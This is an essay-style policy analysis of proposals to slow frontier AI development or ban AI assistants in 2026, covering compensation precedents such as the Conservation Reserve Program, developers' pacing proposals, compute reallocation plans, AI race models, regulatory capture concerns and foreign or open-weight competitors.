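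The Conservation Reserve Program rents farmland for 10 to 15 years to keep it unplanted, mostly to reduce erosion. In *Slippage Effects of the Conservation Reserve Program* (2000), JunJie Wu estimated that for every 100 acres farmers retired in the central United States, they began planting about 20 acres elsewhere. Less planting can raise crop prices, and farmers may also replace the fields they retired. Roberts and Bucholtz (2005) argued that Wu's method could produce this result even if farmers had not replaced any retired fields, so the figure is uncertain.

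The programme was more clearly vulnerable to rising prices. It covered nearly 37 million acres in 2007, at a cost of about $1.8 billion a year. Crops then became much more valuable, many farmers let their contracts expire, and by 2015 the programme covered about 24 million. A fixed payment to AI developers would have the same weakness if their participation were voluntary. A ban would hold them in the agreement however much the market grew, but it wouldn't stop a newcomer outside the law's reach.

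### What developers asked for in 2026

AI developers and their staff sought several kinds of restraint in 2026, but the main proposals didn't include compensation. In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow AI development, but didn't yet ask any company to slow down. Experts told Nolan that a company that slowed alone would risk losing ground to less careful rivals, so the labs wanted a neutral party to verify any slowdown and hold everyone to the same rules.

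In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) made a more detailed proposal with three steps. The first was to give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, which Anthropic, the company Amodei runs, committed to doing. The second was common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress among companies in democracies, and the third was coordination with authoritarian governments. Amodei argued that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

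*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlines legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, limits on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace at the frontier. Companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, and all of the rules he outlines would let Anthropic keep selling Claude.

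The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and leaders of six companies signed on 29 September, is less demanding. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of oversight: controls on models during training and deployment, an internal team that checks the controls, an external auditor, and an independent committee of the board. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) notes that nobody announced a way to enforce these commitments.

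The human-facing market grew on the day of the signing. Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) reports that OpenAI presented a new personal assistant and Trump introduced an AI service for people dealing with the federal government. After meeting the executives, Trump also repeated his support for building data centres quickly, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

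State legislatures have come closer to restricting assistants. Duball reports that they have focused on chatbots and automated decisions while Congress is deadlocked. California's 2025 law on companion chatbots, for example, requires companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. Companies receive no compensation for the cost of complying, but they may still sell companion chatbots.

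### Moving computers from research to customers

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose scenario Gan used, has published a plan that would deliberately enlarge the human-facing market. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that AI companies disclose how they use their computing power, have independent auditors check the figures, and move much of that computing power out of research that makes models more capable. They illustrate this with an imaginary company.

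| Use of computing power | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Research that improves capabilities | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The company would have 2.7 times as much computing power for its customers. It could sell more, though prices would probably fall if every company did the same. The extra revenue would partly compensate it for slower research, at no cost to the government. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap on capability research from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. They expect governments to need that year to arrange something more durable.

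An earlier proposal from the same group, *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), would require companies to use at least 70% of their computing power to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research that they publish. During a temporary pause, they might have to use all of it to serve customers.

Those customers could in principle be drug companies and chip designers, but technical AI has far too few buyers. A law that combined these plans with a ban on assistants would therefore leave most of the computers idle. A ban without a limit on research could be worse in one respect, because the imaginary company could move the 19% it had used for customers into research and improve its models faster, at least until it ran out of money.

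Developers' support for pacing is weak evidence that they would accept leaving the assistant market. Mowshowitz concludes from Anthropic's S-1 that the company will accept embedded evaluators unilaterally but expects any further pacing to apply to the whole industry. In his reading, the company also tells investors that it will lose to rivals if it doesn't develop AI that improves its own successors.

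Developers sometimes hold back on their own. Amodei says Anthropic has given up revenue or much of its commercial lead at many points for its mission. Rugaber and colleagues report that OpenAI halted the release of a new model in September over safety concerns. But a company that delays one model can keep selling the previous one.

### Why a company may want a rule that binds it

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed, which improves a firm's chance of building AGI first, and safety, which makes a catastrophe less likely but slows the firm down. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, each spends a larger share on speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

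In the model, firms expect to gain from AGI if there are fewer than a critical number of them, but above that number they expect to lose and race anyway. As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose four firms compete for a prize of 100, with a 40% chance of a catastrophe that costs each firm 60, whoever causes it. A firm that races expects to gain 15 from the prize and lose 24 from the catastrophe, a net loss of 9. If it drops out and the danger stays the same, it expects to lose 24. Dropping out would be better only if it cut the chance of catastrophe below 15%. With two firms and the same danger, each would expect to gain 6.

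A firm in this position has a selfish reason to want a law that slows everyone. In Gan's model, if one firm can credibly commit to more safety, its competitors also slow down to some extent. This can leave all the firms better off, according to the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci find that the wish to be first can lead firms to release AI earlier than would maximise their combined profits, but that firms sometimes wait too long because they hope to learn from their rivals' experiments.

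In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. It can also make AGI safer when there are few firms, because they spend some of the extra resources on safety, but it makes AGI more dangerous when there are too many. A government that paid developers to close their assistants could therefore finance a more dangerous race unless it also limited their research or paid the money directly to shareholders.

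A rule about speed also leaves a prize to win, whereas a ban on assistants removes the income. In the three-firm example, each firm would support a ban without payment only if it expected the ban to spare it more than 20 a year in harm.

In 1969, cigarette makers offered to stop advertising on American television and radio if Congress exempted the agreement from antitrust law. Much of their advertising only cancelled out their competitors', so they could all save money by stopping together. Congress banned the advertisements from January 1971 without compensating anyone. The companies never made a similar offer to stop selling cigarettes.

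### Whether common rules secretly pay the leaders

The economist Woodrow Eckard later found signs that the broadcast ban had weakened competition among cigarette makers, partly because new brands found it harder to attract customers. Critics expect rules on AI to have a similar effect. In *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, Allyn (2026) reports the objection that a slowdown could strengthen the leading labs just as others are trying to catch up. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial racing is dangerous but notes that Amodei's company is currently winning, and objects to letting the industry regulate itself. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture".

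Such a rule can work like a payment. Suppose a fourth firm considers entering the market in the three-firm example. Each firm would then earn 15 a year, compared with 20 each with three firms, and developing an assistant would cost the newcomer the equivalent of 12 a year. If audits cost every firm another 4, the newcomer would lose money and stay out. The three existing firms would each pay 4 but avoid losing 5, leaving each 1 better off. Customers would bear the cost through higher prices or less choice, and it would not appear in a government budget.

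Bueno de Mesquita replies, in the University of Chicago article, that firms may support common rules because the rules relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety. A selfish firm might therefore ask for a rule that is also good for the public, but this doesn't show that any particular rule is good. The model also partly supports the critics, since having fewer competitors can make the race safer. The public would have to decide whether the added safety is worth the leaders' extra profit.

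Legislators could reduce that profit by exempting small developers from costly audits or by taxing the leading developers. They could also write the standards themselves. Karpf's objection applies more strongly to the Accord than to the AI Futures Project's plan, because the companies that signed the Accord will develop the standards together.

A ban on assistants that let a few licensed companies keep selling them would face a serious charge of favouring the leading companies. That charge would be hard to make against a complete ban, since those companies would lose the most.

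### Sellers the law doesn't reach

The greatest weakness of a domestic ban is that it does not apply to developers in other countries. Zhou (2026) reports in *The China Clause* that Anthropic warned investors in a filing that tighter Western regulation could let competitors in less regulated places grow faster. The United States and China agreed in September to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, but Rugaber and colleagues quote Trump as saying he sees no reason to do more while America is ahead.

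Lifland and colleagues argue that slowing American research would also slow China's, because Chinese companies would have less advanced American models to learn from and fewer secrets to steal. That argument doesn't apply well to assistants, because Chinese companies could take over American companies' customers with the models they already have.

The United States could try to block foreign assistants. In 2024 Congress told TikTok's Chinese owner to sell its American business or lose access to American app stores and hosting companies. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025, but Trump repeatedly postponed enforcing it. A similar law could keep foreign assistants out of American app stores, but American companies would still lose their customers in other countries.

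Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are harder to block. A law could forbid companies to build assistants on them, and that might keep most of the public away, since few people would set up a model at home. But it would do little to stop those who would, or small services operating from abroad. Compensation wouldn't help either, because a developer can't withhold a model it has already published.
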